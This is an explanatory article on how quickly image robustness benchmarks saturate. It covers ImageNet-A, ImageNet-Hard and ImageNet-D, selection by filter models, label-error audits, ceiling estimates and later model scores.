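# How quickly image robustness benchmarks released since 2023 saturate under newer vision models

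## What saturation means and how to measure it

An image robustness benchmark is a set of labelled test pictures that differ in some deliberate way from the pictures on which vision models usually train. The objects may appear as paintings, from odd angles, or half hidden in clutter. These benchmarks test whether a model that recognises a chair in an ordinary photograph still recognises it when the conditions change. Most descend from ImageNet, a large set of web photographs sorted by the object they show, which has been the main yardstick for image classification since the early 2010s. By about 2022 the strongest models had nearly mastered the first ImageNet robustness sets, and from 2023 several groups built harder ones. It is hard to say whether the newer sets will last longer without first defining "mastered", which depends on how a model gets its score.

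### From picture to score

The common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images that models do not train on. A conventional classifier gives an image a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer matches the label. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the ordinary validation images. ResNet-50, a 2015 network still used as a standard reference, has a clean accuracy of about 76%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

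CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. One network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training pushed the lists for a matching picture and caption close together. To classify a picture, a tester writes each of the 1,000 class names into a short caption ("a photo of a goldfinch"), runs the captions through the text network, and picks the one whose list is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Some researchers instead freeze the model and train a thin extra layer on ImageNet's labels (a linear probe), which gives different scores. For the "g" size of SigLIP 2, a Google model of the same family as CLIP, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, list 85.0% on ImageNet zero-shot,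 while Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, got 89.1% with a linear probe. A comparison over time has to use one procedure, and zero-shot scores are easier to find for many models.

A multimodal language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen-VL, takes an image and a question and produces text, instead of choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 outputs. To get a label, testers can list a few candidate classes in the question and ask for one of them, or they can ask openly what the picture shows and use a program to match the reply to a class name. The choice of format can change the score considerably. It also changes the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options.

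Chance correction takes luck out. It rescales a score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that picks the right one of four options 70% of the time has a chance-corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. With 1,000 classes, the same accuracy gives a corrected score of 0.6997, so the correction hardly matters for ordinary ImageNet scoring.

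### Gap, ceiling and lifespan

Suppose a group publishes a new test set on which a model with 76% clean accuracy scores 20%. The release gap is the difference, 56 points: clean accuracy minus accuracy on the new benchmark, for a named model tested when the benchmark came out. A later model will have a gap of its own, and the progress between the two is

share of the release gap closed = 1 − (later gap / release gap)

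The result is 0 if the later model's gap is as wide as the earlier model's, and 1 if the later model does as well on the hard images as on the ordinary ones. It sometimes exceeds 1, when the later model does better on the hard images than on the ordinary ones. Subtracting clean accuracy matters because a model that gains five points on both sets of images has become a better classifier but not a more robust one.

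A score of 100% is rarely attainable because some labels are wrong, some images contain two labelled objects, and some are too dark or blurred for anyone to identify. The ceiling is the highest score that these defects allow. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that the best way to determine ceilings and floors would be to curate every benchmark by hand, which nobody has done for the vast majority. Most published ceilings are therefore rough estimates.

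A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Its useful lifespan runs from its release to that point. The gap can close before a benchmark saturates, as it did on ImageNet-A, where good models' scores still spanned 15 points after the gap had closed.

### ImageNet-A, worked through

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 of the ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a picture if any crop produced the right answer or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then capped how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and graduate students picked clear,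 unambiguous images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter cut 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the cap cut those to 1,452, and the manual selection left 80.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) later tested old and new models on the same benchmarks in *ImageNet-Hard*. ResNet-50 scored 75.75% on ImageNet and 0.21% on ImageNet-A, so the release gap is 75.54 points. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 75.03% and 71.28%, a gap of 3.75 points, so the share closed is 1 − 3.75/75.54, or about 95%. Siméoni and colleagues report that a SigLIP 2 model of comparable size scored 83.1% on ImageNet and 84.3% on ImageNet-A. Its gap is −1.2 points, and the share closed is 102%.

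Siméoni and colleagues also list a CLIP model of the same size that takes larger images, with scores of 76.6% and 77.5%. CLIP dates from 2021, so by this measure a model had closed the gap within two years of ImageNet-A's release.

Few people expected that. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that ten times more training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than ten points, and they hoped better architectures would help more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that only more varied training data helped on several kinds of natural shift. They still judged it "far from closing the performance gaps" and thought new algorithms would probably be necessary. CLIP's image network is fairly standard, and its obvious novelty was training on captions at web scale, so the hunch about data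 looks better in hindsight than the call for new algorithms.

The table compares ImageNet-A with two other early test sets. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with deliberately varied viewpoints and backgrounds. CoCa is a proprietary Google model from 2022, and Perception Encoder is Meta's image-text model from 2025. Accuracies are top-1, in percent, and zero-shot except for ResNet-50. The last column applies the formula to ImageNet-A.

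| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Share of ImageNet-A gap closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 75.75 | 0.21 | 35.39 | 36.18 | 0% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | 75.03 | 71.28 | 87.74 | 66.32 | 95% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CoCa (2022) | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 82.7 | 105% | Bolya and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, size L (2025) | 83.1 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 84.4 | 102% | Siméoni and colleagues |
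| SigLIP 2, size g (2025) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 88.0 | 107% | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder, size G (2025) | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 110% | Bolya and colleagues |

Shares above 100% are suspect because they come mainly from shorter label lists. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 classes, so a model has 199 wrong labels to choose from, compared with 999 on ImageNet, and the 200 leave out many of the near-duplicate classes that models confuse. The effect can be large. When Bolya and colleagues scored models on all 313 ObjectNet classes instead of the 113 that overlap with ImageNet, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.1% for the "g" size of SigLIP 2 and from 73.6% to 59.1% for a much smaller SigLIP 2.

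A fairer reference for ImageNet-A would be accuracy on ordinary images of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues put that at 90% or more for ordinary classifiers. If 90% replaces clean accuracy as the reference, ResNet-50's gap is 89.8 points, of which CLIP ViT-L/14 closes 79%, SigLIP 2 in size L closes 94% and the largest Perception Encoder closes 103%. These shares are probably still a little too high, because the newer models would presumably score above 90% on ordinary images of these classes. By this measure, the gap had not closed by 2021 but has now closed or very nearly closed.

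Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Three models in the table have passed that mark, so it cannot be a hard limit. Human accuracy reflects people's mistakes on correctly labeled images as well as defects in the dataset. A plateau in the scores is a better guide to the ceiling. The best ImageNet-R score was 96.5% in 2022 and 96.6% in 2025, which indicates saturation. Over the same three years, the best ImageNet-A score in the table rose by only 2.4 points, and ObjectNet still had some room for improvement.

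### The selection effect

ImageNet-A and some other benchmarks are built with a filter model, meaning a model whose mistakes decide which images go in. The filter model scores near zero on such a benchmark, and a different model of equal ability will score higher because the images were not chosen from its own mistakes. The difference between their scores is therefore not evidence of progress.

The effect is visible in the ImageNet-A scores that Taesiri and colleagues collected. Random guessing among 200 classes gives 0.5%, and ResNet-50 scores less than half of that. AlexNet, a 2012 network with a clean accuracy of 56.16%, scores 1.75%, eight times as much as ResNet-50. ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer whose clean accuracy matches ResNet-50's to two decimal places, scores 9.64%. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern across all their models. On most natural shifts, accuracy on the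 shifted images rises smoothly with accuracy on the original ones. On ImageNet-A, the curve has what they call a "knee" at ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker models score near chance, and scores climb steeply for stronger ones.

The ViT-B/32 comparison suggests that this explains roughly nine of the 75 points of later progress, because changing the model gained about that much without improving clean accuracy. The figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from one pair of models and the transformer may have real advantages. Subtracting it still leaves most of CLIP's 71%. The images were also hard for networks that were not used to select them, such as DenseNet-121, for which Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 2% accuracy.

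A second quirk of ImageNet-A inflates the gap. Taesiri and colleagues found that its objects tend to be small and in the middle of the frame. Enlarging each picture and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% without changing the network, so part of its apparent failure to recognise objects was due to framing. The baseline is slightly different elsewhere in the same study, at 0.21%.

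One partial remedy is to stop reading the gap of a single model. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness. They fit a curve through many standard models, giving the accuracy on the shifted set that a model of a given clean accuracy would normally reach, and count only what a new model achieves above that curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from clean accuracy

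A model that lies on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however high its score. Their example shows why ranking by raw accuracy is misleading. One model drops from 80% to 75% under the shift, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five. Measuring effective robustness requires scores from dozens of models, and few newer benchmarks come with that many. The practical substitute is the release gap of a model not used in the filtering, where the makers tested one.

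### What studies of benchmark lifetimes have found

In the first large survey, Ott and colleagues took results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of scores, and traced how the best result on each changed over time. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so the lifespan of the others can't be judged. From the benchmarks with enough data, they sorted 1,079 score curves by shape. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 rose quickly and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump. The flat curves are the most relevant here, but they are ambiguous, because a curve can go flat when scores reach the ceiling, when methods stall, or when people lose interest. The survey ends in 2022, so it covers none of the benchmarks released since 2023.

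More recent studies deal with language models and mostly with text. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, and called a benchmark saturated once any model passed 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025, and the two older ones both test video understanding. The 80% threshold is convenient but crude, because models had passed it on ImageNet-A by 2022, yet scores on it still separate stronger models from weaker ones, though less and less clearly. Deveci and Ataman also noticed that the companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. A lack of recent scores can therefore mean that a benchmark is saturated, but it can equally mean that nobody ever adopted it.

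Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the most careful definition of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, which they take to be the best score so far. If the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the five models are too close to tell apart, and the paper treats 0.7 and above as high. It uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large test sets do not dominate the comparison.

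Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 reached 0.7. Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a modest trend that is not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

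Akhtar and colleagues left out image benchmarks, but their index can be applied to them. The five highest ImageNet-A scores listed by Bolya and colleagues range from 92.6% down to 90.1%, which gives an index of 0.71, just inside the high band. This calculation uses the square root of the number of images, about 87. With the actual 7,500 images, the index falls to practically zero, because a difference of 2.5 points is then well outside sampling noise. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the same change on their benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same band, although the ranking held up well. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for determining when either one became saturated.

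Benchmarks do saturate, but the cause is less clear. In *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) argue that the cause is repeated use, since each new method has to beat rivals already tuned to the same fixed images and the field slowly overfits. They propose test pools that keep growing, and assembled one of 1.98 million images for ImageNet's classes. The age trend in text benchmarks is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. On ImageNet-A, the big jump in scores came with models trained on far more images, which suggests better models at least as much as overuse of the test.

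### Three kinds of successor

Most new image sets since 2023 follow one of three designs. Merged-hard sets pool older benchmarks and keep only the images that a strong model still gets wrong. The main example is ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues drew from seven earlier sets. Its filter model is CLIP ViT-L/14, so the selection is now biased against CLIP instead of ResNet-50. This kind of filter also tends to collect mislabelled images, because a good model's correct predictions on them count as errors.

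Diffusion-made sets, such as ImageNet-D, consist of pictures generated from written prompts. The makers ask for familiar objects in unlikely settings or materials and again keep the pictures on which their filter models fail. The supply of new images is nearly unlimited, but a generated picture may not match its label.

Controlled-factor sets hold the object fixed and change one thing at a time, such as its background, size or pose. PUG: ImageNet does this with 3D rendering, and ImageNet-E does it by editing existing ImageNet photographs. LAION-C takes a similar approach by applying distortions to images. These sets don't use a filter model, whose mistakes would influence which images are included, so a drop in accuracy can be attributed to the factor that changed.

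## ImageNet-Hard: the leftovers of seven older test sets

ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images, which a model must sort into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Taesiri and colleagues assembled it in the spring of 2023 from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified on all 324 crops from their paper's experiment on framing.

### The zoom study

Most classifiers take a square image, usually 224 by 224 pixels. The standard preparation shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts the square out of the middle. An object near the edge may fall outside the square, and a small one may cover only a few pixels. Taesiri and colleagues wanted to know how many mistakes came from this framing and how many from the network.

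They zoomed each photograph out and in by resizing its shorter side to 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each length, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid and cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, filling any empty margin with black. This gave 324 crops per photograph (36 × 9). A photograph counted as correctly classified if the network gave the right label for at least one crop.

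By this count, AlexNet labels 90.03% of ImageNet correctly, up from 56.16% with the standard crop, and ResNet-50 and CLIP both reach 96.78%. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 rises from 0.21% to 66.68% and CLIP from 71.28% to 98.45%. With a more generous set of labels, only 0.39% of ImageNet's images were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network in every crop. These were mostly dark or blurred pictures, objects in rare forms, optical illusions, and scenes with several objects but incomplete labels.

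Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from learning where to zoom, with features improving less than people assume. The 90% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The best crop is whichever one gives the right answer, so finding it requires knowing the correct label. Random guessing also does well with 324 tries. The paper puts its accuracy at 32.4% for 1,000 classes and 100% for the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, assuming that no guess repeats. With independent guesses, the figures would be about 28% and 80%, and CLIP's 98.45% looks less impressive next to the 80%.

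A stricter count includes only the 36 most useful crops. Random guessing would then score 3.6% on ImageNet and 18% on ImageNet-A, while AlexNet reaches 85.19% on ImageNet and CLIP reaches 97.16% on ImageNet-A, so luck explains little of the effect. Turning the effect into a usable method is harder. Taesiri and colleagues adapted three versions of ResNet-50 to random zoomed-in crops of each test image, without using its label, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.79 points over five test sets. An existing method that used other distortions had gained 2.51 points.

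The images a model gets wrong are more useful for building a benchmark, because if a strong model gets all 324 crops wrong, bad framing is unlikely to be the reason. In the same experiment, CLIP failed on almost no images in ImageNet-A or in ImageNet-R, where it reached 99.20%, so neither set could stay difficult for it much longer.

### From 13,925 images to 10,980

Taesiri and colleagues started with ImageNet's validation images, accepting either the original label or any label from ReaL, a 2020 project in which human raters relabelled those images. They then added ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) and ImageNet-V2, a second validation set that another group collected using the original method.

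The seventh source was ImageNet-C, which applies synthetic damage such as noise or fog to ImageNet photographs. The published version crops each photograph before damaging it, which sometimes removes the object, so ImageNet-Hard uses a version regenerated from the full photographs. It includes six of the 19 kinds of damage, chosen because they were varied and hard for CLIP: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur.

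CLIP ViT-L/14 then tried all 324 crops of every image, and an image stayed in only if every attempt failed.

| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP fails on all 324 crops | – | 13,925 |
| Authors discard hopeless images, such as an all-black picture with the label "great white shark" | 295 | 13,630 |
| Two groups of students check the labels that the first author found doubtful | 2,280 | 11,350 |
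| Authors drop four pairs of classes that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub" | 370 | 10,980 |

The students' check was strict, but it covered less than a quarter of the images. The first author flagged 3,133 as doubtful, and the other 10,497 never went to the students. Three students looked at every flagged image, and 38 others looked at 50 each. An image stayed in if all three accepted its label, or if two did and everyone in the larger group who had seen it agreed. The larger group made only 1,900 checks, so many images never reached it, and any such image was removed if the three students split two to one. Of the flagged images, 853 stayed in.

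Taesiri and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 11 April 2023, and the students worked from 20 April to 4 May, so the 10,980-image set is a revision.

A few of the seven sources supply nearly all of ImageNet-Hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a November 2026 audit from Meta, sampled 600 images at random. Of these, 323 were ImageNet photographs, clean or corrupted, 180 were sketches, 77 came from ObjectNet, and 20 came from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 combined.

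Most of the ImageNet photographs are probably corrupted copies from ImageNet-C. CLIP failed on every crop for only 1.2% of the validation images, or about 600, when ReaL's labels were accepted. Guo counts 5,890 images in the ImageNet half, so roughly 5,300 must have come from ImageNet-C. The same photograph may well appear several times, so the set probably covers fewer distinct scenes than its size suggests. Guo classes 4,551 images as unchanged copies, but by correlating 32-pixel thumbnails, a method that barely detects added brightness or fine noise.

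### Scores at release

For the release scores each model got a single crop, prepared in its usual way. Accuracies are top-1, in percent.

| Model | Input size (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | Release gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 224 | 56.16 | 7.34 | 48.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 75.75 | 14.74 | 61.01 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 75.75 | 18.52 | 57.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 75.03 | 1.86 | 73.17 |
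| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 88.40 | 39.00 | 49.40 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 was the filter model, so its score was bound to be close to zero. The version that takes 336-pixel images also scored close to zero, at 2.02%.

ViT-B/32 has nearly the same clean accuracy as CLIP but scored about 17 points higher on ImageNet-Hard. That gap is a fair first estimate of how much the selection effect lowered CLIP's score. OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, gives a similar estimate. Its best ViT-L/14, which has the same design but was trained on different web data, scored 15.60%.

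The selection effect probably lowers scores for the rest of the CLIP family too. Taesiri and colleagues tested 68 OpenCLIP models and none reached 16%. The best, the much larger ViT-bigG-14, got 15.93%, barely ahead of ResNet-50. Guo measured effective robustness by comparing each model's score with the one predicted from its clean accuracy, using a curve fitted to 67 ordinary classifiers. On average, 22 zero-shot image-text models scored 3.7 points below the prediction. They were 12.5 points below it on the ImageNet half, but 6.5 points above it on the sketches, ObjectNet and the smaller sources. Their usual advantage on drawings and odd viewpoints seems to hide much of the selection effect here. Using several filter models, as *ImageNet-D* (2024) does with four, would not necessarily remove a bias that a whole family shares.

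ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and EfficientNet-L2 were not used in the filtering, so their gaps of 49 to 61 points are better evidence of difficulty. AlexNet's gap is as narrow as EfficientNet-L2's only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. AlexNet lost 87% of its accuracy, while EfficientNet-L2 lost 56%.

Taesiri and colleagues noticed that models with larger inputs tended to do better. EfficientNet-B0 scored 16.57% at 224 pixels, B7 scored 23.20% at 600, and L2 scored 39.00% at 800. These networks also differ greatly in size, and L2 was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. When they enlarged the images to 4K with GigaGAN, an image generator that adds artificial detail, every model they tested scored lower, and EfficientNet-L2 fell to 28.42%.

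The ImageNet-Hard paper sorted EfficientNet-L2's remaining errors by asking OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo how closely each wrong answer was related to the correct label. It put 39.4% of the errors between related classes, such as bucket and barrel, and 60.6% between distant ones, such as cloak and jigsaw puzzle. The language model compared only the words and never saw the images, so its ratings can't show why an answer was distant. A distant answer can mean that the network failed badly on a strange image, that it named another object in the scene, or that the label was wrong.

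### Wrong labels and the ceiling

Taesiri and colleagues inspected the images and estimated that 14.7% of the labels were noisy. If a model can never score on those images, the highest possible accuracy is 100 − 14.7 = 85.3%. The researchers did not describe how they made the estimate, and later evidence suggests it was too low.

Guo's audit uses ReImageNet, a 2026 relabelling of the validation images in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Of the 5,464 ImageNet-Hard images whose labels the audit could judge, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. In ReaL, 39% of the matched images have no label at all, because the raters rejected every class they were offered. Among ordinary validation images, the share is only 6%.

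ReImageNet doesn't cover the sketches, ObjectNet or the smaller sources, so one volunteer labelled 200 images from them without seeing any model's output. The volunteer could not decide on 57 and judged 41% of the rest to be mislabelled. For ObjectNet the share was 66%, but some of those labels may be correct, because they record what the photographer put in front of the camera even if it is unrecognisable in the image. This makes little difference to the highest accuracy a model could reach, since a model can't identify an unrecognisable object either. On control images with known answers, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels. Guo estimates that 36% of labels across the whole benchmark are wrong, or 44% after correcting for such misses.

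So many wrong labels got through because of the filter. Guo ran it on all 50,000 ordinary validation images, of which 11.1% have wrong labels. CLIP failed on all 324 crops for 3.3% of the images, and 53.6% of those were mislabelled. Zooming explains part of this. When CLIP's answer for the standard crop didn't match the label, its answer for some other crop did 91.1% of the time if the label was correct, but only 74.9% of the time if it was wrong. A mislabelled image that CLIP missed at first was therefore nearly three times as likely to stay in the set as a correctly labelled one.

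The ceiling is higher than the 56% to 64% obtained by subtracting Guo's error rates from 100%, because models often match wrong labels. BEiTv2-L, a Microsoft image model from 2022, gave the benchmark's answer on 50.8% of the 697 images in which ReImageNet's annotators found no ImageNet object. It may have learned ImageNet's labelling habits in training, or the annotators may have overlooked some objects.

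Guo's results allow a better estimate. The best of 103 classifiers scores 42.2% on the whole set, and 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors are on images whose labels were questioned in the audit. If the best model kept its correct answers and fixed all its errors on images with unquestioned labels, it would score between 72% and 76%. This estimate is still rough because, outside the ImageNet half, the labels were questioned on the basis that two multimodal language models both rejected them.

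Bad labels explain only part of the remaining difficulty. On the 4,767 ImageNet photographs that do contain an ImageNet object, BEiTv2-L scored 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% when only ReImageNet's classes counted as correct. It gained points on images where a wrong label had counted against it, but lost almost as many where it had matched a wrong label. Even with clean labels, it misclassified about a third of these images. Guo's audit is a single-author paper whose code and data are not yet public, so nobody else has been able to check these figures.

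### Later scores

Hardly anyone has published new results on ImageNet-Hard since 2023. In November 2025, HyperAI's leaderboard page *Image Classification On Imagenet Hard* listed two scores, 39.00% for EfficientNet-L2 and 2.02% for the 336-pixel CLIP, both from the original paper. CodeSOTA, another leaderboard, listed none in May 2026. Such sites miss many results, but ImageNet-Hard is also absent from two published comparisons of newer models. Bolya and colleagues' zero-shot comparison of Perception Encoder with SigLIP 2 covers six of ImageNet-Hard's seven sources, and Siméoni and colleagues test a version of DINOv3 with a text network on four of them. There seems to be no published ImageNet-Hard score for SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder or DINOv3.

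The only later scores that compare directly with those from 2023 are Guo's, from November 2026. Each of the 103 classifiers used its own published input size and chose among all 1,000 classes, as in the original test. The best got 42.2%, 3.2 points above EfficientNet-L2's score at release. If its clean accuracy is also near 88.4%, it has closed about 6% of the gap between EfficientNet-L2's clean and ImageNet-Hard accuracy. When Guo accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones, the best score rose to 55.5%. Top-ten models moved by at most one place, so the benchmark still ranks strong models fairly consistently despite its label errors.

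In the 2026 results, the best of the 103 models on the ImageNet half is BEiTv2-L, with 62.5%, although it is older than ImageNet-Hard. No model exceeds 42.2% overall, so BEiTv2-L can score at most about 19% on the other half, which consists of the sketches, ObjectNet and the smaller sources. A single accuracy figure for ImageNet-Hard thus averages two quite different tests, and two models with the same total may have very different strengths.

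*Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) tested multimodal language models by turning ObjectNet and other classification sets into multiple-choice questions. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL averaged 92.7% across the conventional sets, about level with SigLIP. A multiple-choice score on ImageNet-Hard would not be comparable with 42.2%, and it would also depend on which wrong options the tester offered. These models seem to have no ImageNet-Hard score in either the multiple-choice or the original format.

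Guo showed some of the images to two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether each label in a sample was right, giving a short list of alternatives. On 301 ImageNet photographs whose true labels were known, 32% of the labels were wrong, and the two models agreed in rejecting 17%. About three quarters of these joint rejections were correct, and they covered 40% of the wrong labels. These results measure how well the models check labels and can't be converted into a classification score.

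The best classifier in Guo's test scored 42.2%, about 30 points below the 72–76% estimate and well below even the pessimistic one, so ImageNet-Hard is not saturated for those 103 models. The published scores are not enough to tell whether it is saturated for the newest image-text models or for multimodal language models. A sudden jump to 60% or 70% would also need checking image by image, because a model can gain points here by matching ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

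## ImageNet-D: hard images made with a diffusion model

Many of ImageNet-Hard's wrong labels come from photographs that other people took and labelled for other purposes. A generated picture starts with its label, because the prompt names the object the picture should show. Chenshuang Zhang and four colleagues at KAIST in South Korea, the University of Michigan and McGill University used this idea to build ImageNet-D, released in March 2024. It contains 4,835 generated pictures of everyday objects, each with an unusual background, texture or material.

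### The pool of pictures

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated all the images in *ImageNet-D*. It is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written prompt. Zhang's team took the 113 object categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share and paired each one with every entry in three lists from Broden, an older collection of images labelled for scenes, textures and materials.

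| What changes | Entries in the list | Example of a prompt | Prompts for 113 categories | Pictures in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | "A backpack in the wheat field" | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | "A knitted backpack" | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | "A backpack made of leather" | 3,616 | 573 |

The category in the prompt became the picture's label.

Before the hard images were selected, CLIP ViT-L/14 was more accurate on the generated pictures, such as a backpack in a wheat field, than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It recognised 95.79% of the pictures with altered backgrounds, 94.02% of those with altered textures and 93.75% of those with altered materials, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet in the same tests. The generated pictures may be easier because a prompt for one object tends to produce a picture of one clear object. For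 CLIP, at least, the difficulty of ImageNet-D comes from the selection of images after they were generated.

Zhang's team did not publish the size of the pool, but their figures imply that it held at least about 107,000 pictures. CLIP ViT-L/14 got only 4% to 6% of the pool wrong, including all 4,835 pictures in the final set. The final set is therefore less than 5% of the pool.

### Four filter models

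The benchmark includes only images that four models all misclassified: CLIP ViT-L/14, its 336-pixel version, a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, and an ordinary ResNet-50. *ImageNet-D* calls such an image a "shared failure". The team hoped that images too hard for several known models would also be too hard for models it had not tested.

Zhang's team tested different numbers of filter models before settling on four. Using eight candidates, five from the CLIP family and three ordinary networks, they built test sets from the images that one model got wrong, that two got wrong together, and so on up to eight. They then tested CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which had played no part in the filtering. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are early multimodal language models from 2023 that each join an image network to Vicuna, an open language model. All three held-out models scored lower as the number of filter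 models grew, and the decline slowed after four. The published curves cover altered backgrounds, and the team found the same trend for textures and materials.

The filter models' mistakes carry over to the three test models, but the two groups are less independent than they look. CLIP ViT-B/16 is a smaller version of CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on the same data. LLaVA uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, so when the encoder misses an object, LLaVA's language model gets little information about it. MiniGPT-4 uses a different image encoder, which makes it the most independent test of the three. Its accuracy also fell as filter models were added, so some of the difficulty extends beyond the models used to select the images.

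According to the ImageNet-D paper, an ideal hard test would contain only images that every tested model gets wrong. All of those models would score zero on such a test, so it could not rank them. A stronger filter model would presumably select different, harder images from the same pool, but these would need new human checks.

In a separate experiment, the team's baseline ResNet-50 scored 10.22% on ImageNet-D, which doesn't fit the description of the filter. An ordinary ResNet-50 was one of the four filter models, and a filter model should score zero. The two networks may have had different weights, or the team may have scored them against different lists of labels. The baseline scored between the smaller ResNet-34 (9.68%) and the larger ResNet-101 (12.64%), so the filter does not seem to have lowered its score.

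### The same filter on ordinary photographs

Zhang's team also applied the filter to ImageNet, keeping the photographs that all four models got wrong. This is the most informative control in the paper, because these photographs are real and were not chosen for unusual backgrounds or materials.

| Model | All of ImageNet | ImageNet photographs that the filter kept | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
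| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

All three models scored 7 to 11 points lower on the filtered photographs than on ImageNet-D. The team concluded that generated pictures are about as good as natural ones at exposing mistakes that models share, and cheaper to collect. The results also mean that filtering ordinary photographs could have produced at least as much difficulty without the generator.

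The filtered photographs are probably harder partly because of bad labels, some of which may be impossible to match. Guo's audit showed that this kind of filter tends to collect bad labels from ImageNet, whereas people checked the pictures in ImageNet-D and removed many of the bad ones.

### The human check and the ceiling

Like ImageNet-Hard's filter, this one was bound to collect mislabeled images, in this case because Stable Diffusion does not always generate what the prompt describes. Graduate students first searched the filtered images for good-quality ones that showed a single object of the right category. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked a sample of the images the students had selected.

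According to the supplement to *ImageNet-D*, workers judged batches of up to 20 pictures, each shown with an object's name, its definition and a link to its Wikipedia page. They were asked whether they could recognise the object in the picture, even if its background, material or style was rare, and whether someone could use the thing in the picture as that object. To catch careless answers, each batch included a picture that clearly showed the named object, one that clearly did not, and a repeat. The team discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 batches, and the team reported 91.09% agreement.

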